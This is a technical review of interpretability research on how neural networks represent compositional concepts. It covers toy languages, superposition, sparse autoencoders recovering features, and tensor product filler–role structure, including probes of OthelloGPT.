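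The tree language uses brackets to mark a nested structure. The last token must belong to the same category as the closest earlier token that c-commands it. A token c-commands another if the node directly above it in the tree also contains the other. The network therefore can't find the relevant token by its position alone. With 2,000 contexts and 16 labels, the category structure peaked later than in the other languages and was still faintly visible at epoch 10,000. Networks of width 8 and 16 kept more of this structure than wider ones.

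Colour and shape fully determine the label in the colour–shape language, but the rule in the tree language determines only the category of the last token, not which member of the category it is. If the generator chooses the member at random, a network can predict it only by memorising individual contexts. The early structure would then contain everything that carries over to new contexts, and the label structure that appears in the late phase would be memorisation.

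### Where the early structure comes from

Every context is unique, but contexts share tokens. In the colour–shape language, "dark red" and "light red" each occur in about 130 contexts, with four different labels. The network can learn from this that the shades of red belong together.

Zhao and colleagues analyse the effect in a model with no attention and no hidden layers. The model adds up the embeddings of a context's tokens, rescales the sum to length 1 and takes its inner product with each of the eight label vectors. For the proofs, they fix the label vectors in the collapsed arrangement and replace the variants with the plain values "red" and "circle".

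In the first step of gradient descent, each context pushes the embeddings of its own tokens towards its label vector. With 100 contexts per label, the number's embedding receives one push, "red" receives 400 and "circle" receives 200. Write w for a label vector. Apart from a constant factor and a small error term, the vector of a red-circle context then changes by

201 w(red circle) + 100 [w(red square) + w(red triangle) + w(red star) + w(blue circle)]

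The five labels in this sum are those that share at least one value with a red circle. We can split the change into the patterns used earlier for tables of attributes. The colour pattern grows with strength 1 + 4 × 100 = 401, the shape patterns with strength 1 + 2 × 100 = 201, and the interactions of colour with shape with strength 1. An equidistant arrangement needs all of these patterns equally, so the interactions are much too weak at first.

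If the starting vectors are negligibly small, the formula gives a red circle a cosine of 0.43 with the other red shapes, −0.14 with the blue circle and −0.71 with the other blue shapes. Colour affects the cosine more than shape does because twice as many contexts share a colour as share a shape.

The same formula predicts no early structure if no two contexts share a token, because the terms with 400 and 200 pushes disappear and each vector moves only towards its own label. The experiments therefore do not show structure emerging from unrelated composite tokens.

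The later phase depends on rescaling all vectors to length 1. With this rescaling, the loss on a context is lowest when its vector points in the same direction as its label vector. The model can reach this minimum because the identification number gives each context its own embedding, which can cancel whatever "red" and "circle" add. At the minimum, the vectors of contexts with the same label coincide, and those of contexts with different labels have a cosine of −1/7. Without the rescaling, the model keeps its shared-factor structure even at convergence.

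One theorem covers only the first training step and assumes that all labels start out almost equally likely. The other assumes that gradient descent reaches the global minimum. Simulations cover the training in between. With 40 contexts and 100,000 steps, and also with all 800 contexts, the model aligned first with the shared factors and then with the labels. Training the label vectors as well mainly delayed this change. The effect therefore does not require attention or depth, but a model that only adds up embeddings ignores word order and could not handle the tree language.

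The transformers in Shai and colleagues' noisy experiments followed a similar sequence, first learning a nearly factored representation and later adding dimensions for the correlations. In both cases, the network gains a lot early from learning the parts, and it learns what is specific to each combination later.

### When a context has several possible next tokens

The end state is different if the same context appears with different continuations. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) groups identical contexts and records which tokens ever follow each one. It then analyses a model with a freely trainable vector for every context and every token, trained until its loss reaches the minimum the data allow.

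The model's scores split into two parts. One reproduces the relative frequencies of the tokens that can follow a context. The other separates these tokens from the impossible ones. This second part grows without limit, as in the latent conditional model, and eventually determines the direction of the context's vector. It depends only on which tokens are possible, so the vectors of contexts with the same possible next tokens end up pointing the same way, even if the frequencies differ.

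Zhao, Behnia and colleagues propose an approximation for sets that only partly overlap. They write each set as a list of zeros and ones over the vocabulary, subtract the list's mean and take the cosine between two lists. If one context allows a red circle or a red square, and another allows a red square or a red triangle, they share one of their two tokens and their cosine is 1/3. A context that allows only a blue triangle or a blue star has a cosine of −1/3 with the first. If each context allows just one token, every pair of different sets has a cosine of −1/7, as in the collapsed arrangement.

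One test used text from TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, reduced to a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct five-word contexts. After a four-layer transformer was trained almost to the minimum loss, the similarities between its representations of contexts closely resembled those predicted from the data alone. For example, the representations of "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" pointed in similar directions because similar words follow both contexts. The similarities in a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 complete stories also matched the predictions. The final patterns appeared early in training, and here further training strengthened them.

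*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) examines which concepts this geometry contains. Its small example uses sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", followed by any organism that fits. The strongest component of the table of possible continuations separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer learned the broad groups by epoch 20 and finer ones, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. This matches the broad-to-narrow order described earlier.

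In larger samples from TinyStories and Wikipedia, each with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts, most single components had no recognisable meaning. Grouping words by their signs on the five to seven strongest components gave clearer categories, such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months. The same method found interpretable groups in GPT-2's word vectors. The researchers interpreted word clouds by eye, so the evidence shows that such groups exist but not how much of the geometry they explain.

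The theory requires at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary, but large language models have far fewer. Real text also mixes the two kinds of supervision, since the first few words of a document often recur with different continuations, while a context of thousands of words almost never recurs. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the short contexts help establish structure that the long ones then use, or are too small a share of the data to matter.

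### The effect of timing and layer on a measurement

At epoch 30, the largest colour–shape network appeared to organise contexts by colour and shape. At epoch 10,000, the same measurement suggested that it mainly stored eight separate labels. In this language, contexts that shared a factor could remain more similar than others in the early and middle layers while the final layer became more label-like. In the template and tree languages, the upper layers often showed both shared factors and labels strongly, so the layers don't divide neatly into "semantic" early ones and label-driven late ones.

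Information about colour can remain after the similarity fades. As explained earlier, a linear probe can read colour perfectly even from eight equidistant points. A probe can therefore score perfectly on familiar combinations in either phase, and only the Gram matrix or a test on left-out combinations can distinguish the two phases.

### How far this applies to real language models

Real language models may never leave the early phase completely. The colour–shape networks train on every identification number 10,000 times, so memorising what each number stands for improves their predictions. In a single pass over fresh text, learning a feature unique to one context does not improve any later prediction because the feature never returns, while learning about "dark red" does because the term comes up again. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues noted in 2024 that the leading models of the time did not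 reach the minimum loss that their theory assumes. But training on all three one-hot languages makes repeated passes over the same data, and Zhao and colleagues leave training on fresh data to future work.

Abrahao provides indirect evidence from public checkpoints of two language model families, Pythia and OLMo-2. He sorts next tokens into ten categories by clustering their average context vectors. He then splits the variance of the context vectors into variance between categories, between tokens within a category, and between contexts followed by the same token.

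In Pythia, the share of variance between categories rose sharply at training steps 32 to 64 and peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand steps. It fell to 5 to 7 per cent by mid-training, then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. OLMo-2 met three of the four criteria that Abrahao had registered in advance, and its low point came after about the same number of training tokens as Pythia's. The early peak and decline resemble the toy results, but the partial recovery does not.

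The decline was also not a collapse onto labels. In 13 of 14 trained models, differences between contexts followed by the same token still accounted for 79 to 91 per cent of the variance, whereas full collapse would reduce this to zero. Abrahao argues that this variance stores information about the context. Two contexts can both be followed by "queen" in the data even if the word was almost certain in one and only possible in the other. A model that predicts these probabilities correctly cannot give both contexts the same vector.

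The comparison with the toy networks is loose. Abrahao's categories come from the models' own vectors and only partly match parts of speech. Their share of the variance can also fall simply because other differences grow. A closer test would follow known factors, such as tense or number, through a single pass over fresh text.

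## More concepts than dimensions: what sparse autoencoders recover from combined features

A language model has a few thousand dimensions at each position, but it probably represents many more concepts than that. Researchers use the term superposition for when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which makes the features interfere with each other. A feature here is any single quantity the network might store, such as how red something is. Superposition makes features hard to find because there are too many for each to have a perpendicular direction. Researchers look for them with sparse autoencoders, and they can use toy models to test whether the autoencoders find the right ones.

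### How rare features share dimensions

In 2022 Anthropic demonstrated superposition in a small network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then tries to restore the list:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ in which the network stores feature i. For a single feature, the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features and represents their interference with feature i.

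Two features can share one dimension if their directions are opposite, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 0.6, then h = 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and ReLU(−0.6) = 0, both correct. Errors occur only when both features are active.

Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its strength is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With no bias, sharing the dimension gives an average squared error of p²/3. Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting the average of the other gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing has about a hundredth of that error when p is 0.01, but four times as much when both features are always active.

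Anthropic found that the best arrangement changes abruptly as features become rarer. With more features, the directions form regular shapes, such as a pentagon for five equally rare features in two dimensions. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon interfere positively, and a small negative bias removes much of this interference.

### Features that exclude or accompany each other

In compositional data, exactly one value of each factor is active. Red and blue never occur together, so a network can store them without error as opposite directions along one dimension. Four shapes fit into a plane as the corners of a square, because the inner products between different corners are 0 or −1 and the ReLU removes negative interference. The two colours and four shapes therefore fit into three dimensions without loss, even though none of these values is rare.

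Anthropic's networks tended to give mutually exclusive features opposite directions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a similar network on two sets of 100 features. Each example drew two features from only one of the sets. The entries of WᵀW between the sets varied more than those within them and included very large negative values. They describe the note as very preliminary.

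Anthropic's networks stored features that tend to occur together in perpendicular directions if there was room, and close together if there was not. With even less room, they merged two features a and b into (a + b)/√2 and discarded the difference, so no later analysis of h can recover it.

Interference between correlated features can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's network on examples that each record which of 10,000 common words occur in a short stretch of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas".

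A network can rely heavily on the surrounding words to reconstruct a word such as "Beatles". When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real contexts, the R² for "Beatles" was above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the validation examples that contained it. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

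Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a linear map can recover the features despite their overlap. By this definition, the factored representation of the coloured shapes is linear superposition. If every active value has strength 1, a linear map can recover all six values from four dimensions, because anything that is not red must be blue. Arranging the shapes in a square saves another dimension, but recovering the values then requires the ReLU.

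Linear superposition also needs smaller weights. Storing 10,000 words mainly by filtering out interference requires directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths total about 10,000. A linear projection onto 200 dimensions needs a total of just 200, but it works well only if the words are strongly correlated. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, therefore favours linear superposition. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

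A single network can use both kinds of superposition. With 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, while 4,073 others needed the nonlinearity.

Geometric structure can also arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained an MLP to predict the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once. A linear probe trained on some of the cities recovered the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The task requires the coordinates, so a map-like arrangement of embeddings does not by itself show that nearby cities occur together in the data.

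### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder receives only the compressed vectors h. It expands each one into a longer list f, in which most entries should be zero, and rebuilds h from that list:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f is the activation of one unit. Papers often call these units latents, but they are not the generator's latent factors. The column of W_d that belongs to a unit is its direction, and researchers interpret this direction as a candidate feature. A typical loss is

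|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by halving the activations and doubling the lengths of the directions.

Researchers hope that each unit will represent one feature of the original network. But the loss penalizes only reconstruction error and total activation, with no term for matching the original features.

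### Pairs instead of parts

In the 2024 LessWrong post on composed features mentioned at the start, Anders and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders recover the parts of composed data. Their data have two sets of two features, x₁ and x₂ (say, red and blue) and y₁ and y₂ (circle and star). Each example has one feature from each set, with strengths between 0 and 1.

They first trained Anthropic's network with two hidden dimensions. It stored red and blue in opposite directions on one axis, and circle and star in opposite directions on a perpendicular axis. As explained above, features that exclude each other can share a dimension no matter how often they occur, but the result surprised them because superposition was thought to require rare features and each feature here is active in half of the examples.

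Sparse autoencoders trained on the hidden vectors mostly learned diagonal directions, which stand for pairs such as x₂ with y₁, or blue circle. When both features always had equal strength, only one of five autoencoders with the same settings found any of the original features. When the strengths were independent, the autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly, across nearly all the learning rates and values of λ tested. Adding a penalty on similar directions did not help.

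The sparsity penalty explains why the autoencoder tends to learn units for pairs of features, such as "red circle". A red circle in which both features have strength A lies at the point (A, A). With one unit for red and one for circle, the activations add up to 2A. With a single unit along the diagonal, the activation is the point's distance from the origin, √2 A, or about 1.41A. Both solutions reconstruct the point exactly, but the single unit has a lower penalty.

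If the strengths differ, a point (a, b) also needs activation along the other diagonal. Exact reconstruction then requires a total activation of √2 times the larger strength, compared with a + b along the axes. The table gives the average total for four units, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Data | Units along the axes | Units along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
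| Two features, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Three quarters of examples with only one feature | 0.63 | 0.77 |

### When the generator's labels are a fair answer key

Readers of the post objected that the autoencoder receives only points in a plane, without the labels "red" and "circle". When the strengths are equal, all the points lie on two diagonal lines, so one direction and one number are enough to describe each point. "Blue circle, 0.8" is a simpler description than "blue, 0.8, and circle, 0.8", and nothing in the data favors the original axes. Anders conceded this, and learning pairs was not really a mistake for this dataset.

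A generator's labels are therefore a fair answer key only if the data distinguish them from other descriptions. The data do so when the strengths are independent. The points then fill a square evenly, and the two coordinates are independent along the original axes but not along the diagonals, since a point near a corner is far out on one diagonal and must be close to zero on the other. Contrary to the comment mentioned earlier, PCA does not favour the diagonals, because the variance of an evenly filled square is the same in every direction. A method that looks for independent coordinates could find colour and shape. The sparse autoencoder instead minimises total activation, which slightly favours the pairs.

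Anders and colleagues also tried data in which three quarters of the examples contained only one feature. More of the autoencoders found the original features in this data, but not reliably. The table shows that the original features have the lower penalty here, so when an autoencoder reconstructs the data almost exactly but misses them, it is probably because training did not find the best solution. Another reader had noticed that even with equal strengths, many of the autoencoders did not reach the lowest possible loss.

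Theorems about recovery assume away much of this difficulty. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes that each example contains few features, different features rarely occur together, and their directions are nearly perpendicular. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that autoencoders can fully recover features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap. Coloured shapes violate such assumptions, because every example combines a colour with a shape and each colour occurs in half of the examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that in the extreme case, where two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

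Even if we know all the feature directions, the decomposition of a vector may not be unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a sufficient condition based on the spark, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent. If each vector combines at most m features, a spark above 2m guarantees a unique decomposition. In the network of Anders and colleagues, m is 2, so the spark would have to be above 4. But the directions for red and blue are opposite, and therefore linearly dependent, so the spark is only 2. The generator's rule that red and blue never occur together would remove the ambiguity, but the autoencoder is not given this rule.

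### Larger autoencoders and nested concepts

The number of units also affects whether an autoencoder can learn combinations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might use six units, one per value, with two active at a time, while a larger one could use nine, one per combination, with one active. For the five factors of Shai and colleagues, the choice would be between 17 units with five active and 432 with one active. If all the values have perpendicular directions of length 1, using one unit per combination reduces the penalty for an example from 5 to √5, or about 2.24.

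Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in real language models. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2 small and found that some units in the larger ones resembled several units in a smaller one. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions learned by the first. The second autoencoder split a unit for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

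This suggests that larger autoencoders learn combinations, but it cannot show whether the language model itself represents them as combinations or as separate concepts. A model could represent Einstein as a separate concept and still place him near scientists and Germany.

Nested concepts cause a related problem called feature absorption. Every dog is an animal, so a faithful autoencoder would activate both an "animal" unit and a "dog" unit for a dog. If the two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1, the activations add up to 2. The autoencoder can instead use one unit for animals other than dogs and another for "animal and dog". A dog then activates only the combined unit, so a researcher using the first unit to detect animals would miss every dog. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the total activation falls from 2 to √2. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the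 sparsity penalty decreases steadily as absorption increases. Absorption needs no more units than the faithful solution, so limiting the size of the autoencoder does not prevent it.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a different effect, in which specific concepts such as apple and pear disappear into a shared "fruit" direction. Their loss charges a fixed amount λ for each active unit. If k specific concepts are active, separate units cost kλ. A single shared unit costs λ, plus an error of α² for each concept whose specific part is lost. The shared unit is therefore cheaper when

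λ > α²k / (k − 1)

In their synthetic data, the switch occurred within 15 per cent of this value in all 30 settings tested. If only one value of a factor is active at a time, k is 1 and the shared unit saves nothing, so this kind of merging should not affect the colours in our example.

### What trained autoencoders find in larger toy models

These calculations describe low-loss solutions, but training may not find them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. At most eight features were active at once on average, and in some of the data, certain features occurred only with a parent feature. An earlier theoretical result for two nested features predicts a unit that merges parent and child. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders with the standard ReLU and sparsity penalty. None recovered all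 the features, and none contained a unit that met the criterion for a merger.

The autoencoders nevertheless reconstructed their input almost perfectly. The criterion for recovery was a cosine of 0.95 between a true feature and the most similar unit. In each group of 20 autoencoders with the same settings, the typical cosine averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.34 for random directions. The share of active units was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. None of the 3,300 further autoencoders trained with a faster method recovered every feature or produced a merger, although a third of them had too few units to recover every feature.

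The theory predicts a merger for a simpler problem, in which the method finds the best activations for each input instead of computing them with a single ReLU layer. The results therefore do not contradict the theory, but they show that it does not necessarily describe trained autoencoders. Plascencia used only one set of feature directions and one basic architecture, so other data or designs could give different results.

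In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared several newer autoencoder designs. Their synthetic model, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also uses, places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many features form trees, and features with the same parent are mutually exclusive, like the values of a factor. The task was to recover as many features as possible using autoencoders with 4,096 units.

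The best design was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested groups of units so that each group can reconstruct the input by itself. This encourages the smallest group to learn general concepts. The design's average F1 score was about 0.88. F1 combines how often a unit is right when it is active with the share of the feature's occurrences it catches, and a perfect score is 1. Supervised probes on the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974, so most of the information could be read linearly. The comparison is not quite even, because the probes had the correct labels and the autoencoders had only a quarter as many units as there were features. With too few units, an autoencoder can improve its reconstruction by mixing several features in one unit.

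Autoencoders that reconstructed their input more accurately did not necessarily recover the true features better. The Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructed its input relatively poorly. Matching pursuit, which selects units one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the data most accurately, but its units matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increased the overlap between features, matching pursuit reconstructed the data even better while its units matched the features less well.

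*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Earlier methods identified a parent and child by checking that the child is active only when the parent is. Unrelated features can also pass this check, so Tree SAE adds a condition on how the two contribute to the reconstruction. It found more parent–child pairs than existing autoencoders and performed about as well as the best of them on several standard benchmarks. The method addresses nested concepts, but colour and shape are not nested, since neither is a kind of the other.

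## Order and role: how a network keeps track of which concept goes where

In a factored representation, a red circle is a "red" vector plus a "circle" vector. Such sums run into trouble as soon as a scene contains two objects. Suppose the four values have these vectors:

red = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1), circle = (1, 0), square = (1, 1)

The vectors for a red circle and a blue square add up to (6, 4), and so do those for a blue circle and a red square. Any other choice of vectors would also give the two scenes the same sum, because both contain the same four values.

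If a network adds separate vectors for each color and shape, "red circle, blue square" and "blue circle, red square" have the same sum. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A joint representation avoids it by giving each combination of color and shape its own direction. But adding these joint vectors still loses order, since "red circle, blue square" and "blue square, red circle" have the same sum.

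Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, asked what order and role mean for interpretability research, which often treats a network's vectors as unordered sets of features. In their example, a "duck" vector plus a "capybara" vector could describe a duck perched on a capybara or the reverse. They use the term "relational composition" for any mechanism that combines feature vectors while preserving the relations between them.

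### Multiplying what by where

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation as a way to keep track of which concept goes where. It describes a structure as a set of fillers (the contents), each in a role (the place it occupies). Each filler and each role has a vector. Multiplying every entry of a filler's vector by every entry of its role's vector gives a table of products, and the sum of these tables represents the whole structure.

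In the two-object scenes, we can treat the colours as fillers and the shapes as roles. A slash separates the two rows of each table:

| Scene | Circle's colour ⊗ circle | Square's colour ⊗ square | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, blue square | (1, 0 / 2, 0) | (3, 3 / 1, 1) | (4, 3 / 3, 1) |
| blue circle, red square | (3, 0 / 1, 0) | (1, 1 / 2, 2) | (4, 1 / 3, 2) |

The sums now differ. To read out the colour of the circle, we need a vector whose inner product is 1 with "circle" and 0 with "square", such as (1, −1). Its inner products with the two rows of the first sum are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which gives (1, 2), or red. The second sum gives (3, 1), or blue. If we used the circle vector itself, the first scene would give (4, 3), which is red plus blue, because the vectors for circle and square are not perpendicular.

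This step is called unbinding. It is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many role dimensions as roles. The number of entries in the table is the number of filler dimensions times the number of role dimensions. For sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20, giving every filler and role its own dimension takes 20 × 6 = 120 dimensions. A joint representation with one direction per sequence would need about 64 million.

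The table can still be too large for a network's vectors. If fillers and roles both had 512 dimensions, it would have 262,144 entries. Researchers therefore usually test a compressed version,

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where the matrix W maps the flattened table to a vector h of the network's own size.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simpler mechanism that represents the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, with a different matrix for each place. For a flat list, this is equivalent to the tensor product mechanism, because W(f ⊗ r) is linear in f when the role r is fixed, so each role has its own matrix that multiplies f. If the role vectors are linearly independent, W can produce any set of such matrices. An attention layer does something similar when it multiplies vectors from other positions by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

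### Fitting filler–role structure to trained networks

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, from August 2026, tests whether trained networks have this structure. Its toy networks copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. Some are plain recurrent networks, and others are LSTMs or GRUs, which have learned gates. In each network, an encoder reads the sequence into a final state, and a decoder produces the output from that state. All the networks reached perfect accuracy on new sequences, so the final state must contain both the tokens and their order.

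The study then froze the networks and fitted the compressed formula to their states, with tokens as fillers and positions as roles. The average R² was 0.94, with a low of 0.83 for the plain network that reverses sequences. When the decoder received the fitted vector in place of the real state, it still produced the correct output 99.97 per cent of the time.

The same method was applied to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs, with the roles of subject, verb and object. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. For the language models Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, R² was between 0.64 and 0.74, measured at the full stop. These values may be lower because the language models were not trained to summarise a sentence at that point.

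Because every sequence has the same length, these fits cannot show whether a network counts positions from the start or the end. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* uses lists of one to six letters, so the two schemes can be distinguished. In GRUs that reverse lists, roles counted from the end fitted well and roles counted from the start fitted poorly. Roles that combine both counts fitted well on all three tasks and in every architecture tested, including MLPs and transformers.

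Giving every letter the same role, which reduces the formula to a plain sum, failed on all these tasks, but it worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order does not matter. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, fit worse than the 21 combined position roles despite being more flexible.

### Why the analogies work

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* also tested analogies between sequences. For example, the state for 2, 1, 7 minus the state for 3, 1, 0 plus the state for 3, 5, 0 should give the state for 2, 5, 7. The candidate nearest to the result was correct in 99.2 per cent of cases, even though the candidates included the three sequences used in the sum.

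The study derives this result from filler–role structure. In the first position, the calculation is 2 − 3 + 3, which leaves the term for 2. In the second, 1 − 1 + 5 leaves the term for 5, and in the third, 7 − 0 + 0 leaves the term for 7. One copy of the constant b also remains, so the result is exactly the formula for 2, 5, 7.

But the terms cancel in any sum with one term per position, as in the decomposable embeddings of Trager and colleagues, even if the network's vector for "5 in second place" is unrelated to its vector for "5 in first place". Analogies are therefore evidence that the positions contribute separately, but they do not show that the contributions are built from shared filler and role vectors.

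Some of this structure may come from the architecture. In a recurrent network without nonlinear functions, each step multiplies the old state by a matrix U and adds a vector for the new token. After three tokens, the state is

U²x₁ + Ux₂ + x₃

This has the form of matrix binding for any values of the weights, with powers of U as the role matrices. Gates and nonlinear functions disturb this form, but fits to untrained networks would help show how much of the structure is learned.

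A sum over positions can also be hard for a linear probe to decode. In the GRU that reverses sequences, a trained linear probe identified the last token with 100 per cent accuracy but the first with 59 per cent, although the decoder recovered both. The decoder can use nonlinear functions to separate overlapping vectors, as in the toy models of superposition. The probes trained for only five passes through the data, so a better linear probe may exist.

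### Squares and colours in Othello

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for filler–role structure in OthelloGPT, the transformer from the section on probes. It has eight layers and a width of 512, and it learned from transcripts of 20 million Othello games without being shown a board.

Ordinary linear probes need a direction for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, or 192 in total. The labels are "empty", "current player" and "opponent", which the researchers call colours for short. Their alternative probe first maps the network's vector h to a small table B, then scores each square s and colour c as

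score(s, c) = rₛ · (B f_c)

Each square has one vector rₛ, used for every colour, and each colour has one vector f_c, used for every square. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for colours, the probe reached 99 per cent accuracy, matching the ordinary probes while using 58 per cent as many parameters.

Much of this saving arises because a softmax over three labels depends only on the differences between scores, so two directions per square are enough, or 128 for the board. The factored probe uses 52 × 2 = 104 directions, only about a fifth fewer. With 64 dimensions for squares, it could give every square its own two directions, and Lee and colleagues show that it would then be just a rewriting of the ordinary probes.

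At 52 dimensions, the factored form imposes a constraint. If the "empty or occupied" direction for one square is a mixture of those for other squares, the same mixture must work for "current player or opponent". To check that the probe's success was not just due to low rank, the researchers compressed the matrix of ordinary probes to a similar number of parameters, and its accuracy fell to 85 per cent. However, the compression minimised errors in the probe weights rather than errors in classification, so a low-rank probe trained for accuracy would be a fairer comparison.

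In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues gave every square–colour pair an independent random vector and represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. This representation has no shared square or colour vectors, yet a factored probe still reached 99 per cent accuracy. High probe accuracy is therefore not evidence that OthelloGPT shares structure between squares.

OthelloGPT differed from the control in the geometry of its square vectors. About 60 per cent of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were adjacent to it on the board, many more than in the control. The row and column distances between squares explained 54 per cent of the variance in the vectors' similarities, compared with 24 per cent for the random code. OthelloGPT's directions for different squares are therefore related in a way that reflects the board. This supports shared structure among the squares,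 but it does not by itself show that the network stores squares and colours separately and then multiplies them, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that it does.

### Are linear directions projections of something richer?

Lee and colleagues suggest that the directions found by linear probes may be projections of a more structured representation. Alternatively, a network may learn a separate direction for every pair of concept and role, such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object". Both accounts describe h as a sum of directions, but they differ in whether the direction for one pair can be predicted from the directions for others.

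The main fits to sequences and sentences cannot distinguish the two accounts. For 20 tokens and a handful of positions, the fitted formula had 64 filler dimensions and 64 role dimensions, enough for W to assign an arbitrary vector to every pair. W could do the same in the sentence fits, which had at least 128 filler dimensions for 82 words and four role dimensions for three roles. The separate-direction account also needs few directions in these experiments, since there are only 120 pairs for the sequences and 159 for the sentences.

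Both filler–role studies argue that it becomes less plausible for a full language, where thousands of words can fill many grammatical roles. Their argument is about what a network can learn efficiently, so it needs support from measurements of the vectors themselves.

The best available test leaves some token–position pairs out of the fit. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* left out one pair for each of the six positions, such as 2 in first place. The formula then had to predict the states for sequences containing these pairs from its fit to the same tokens in other positions. This would be impossible if each pair had its own independent direction. The decoder produced the right output from the predicted states in 94 per cent of cases on average, with 100 per cent for the plain recurrent networks and between 82 and 96 per cent for the GRUs and LSTMs. The networks themselves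 had seen every pair in training, so this tests how regular their representations are, not whether they can handle new pairs.

The average R² on these sequences was 0.93, which is less informative because a formula that missed one of the six positions completely could still reach about 0.83 if all six contributed equally to the variance.

When the study left out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, R² for the sentence-embedding models fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. But a sentence embedding may largely record that an artist is mentioned, whether as subject or object. The formula could learn this from sentences with the artist as object, then predict much of the embedding for sentences with the artist as subject without capturing the role. The sequence test rules out this explanation for the recurrent networks, because the decoder needs the order to produce the right output.

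Wattenberg and Viégas proposed a related test in 2024. If a network stores pairs as x + Ay, a sparse autoencoder should find two features for each concept, v and Av, which they call echo features. A single matrix that links many such pairs would be strong evidence of shared structure. Features for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" would not be enough, since a network that used unrelated directions for the two would also produce them.

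### What interventions add

When Lee and colleagues edited the state of one or more squares inside OthelloGPT, its predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules require. Edits using the factored probe and the ordinary probes both worked, so the experiment shows that the information affects the model's predictions but doesn't favour either account. They also searched over ten strengths for each edit, which makes success easier for both kinds of probe.

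*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* used pairs of prompts in which "the student will be seen by the" follows either "the linguist will see the student" or "the actor will see the student". Copying an internal vector from one prompt to the other can change the predicted last word. Vectors constructed from the fitted formula had almost the same effects as copied ones across the layers and positions of three language models, with correlations above 0.999. Here too, the result would be the same if the models used separate vectors for "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject". An intervention on a pair left out of the fit could distinguish the two accounts.

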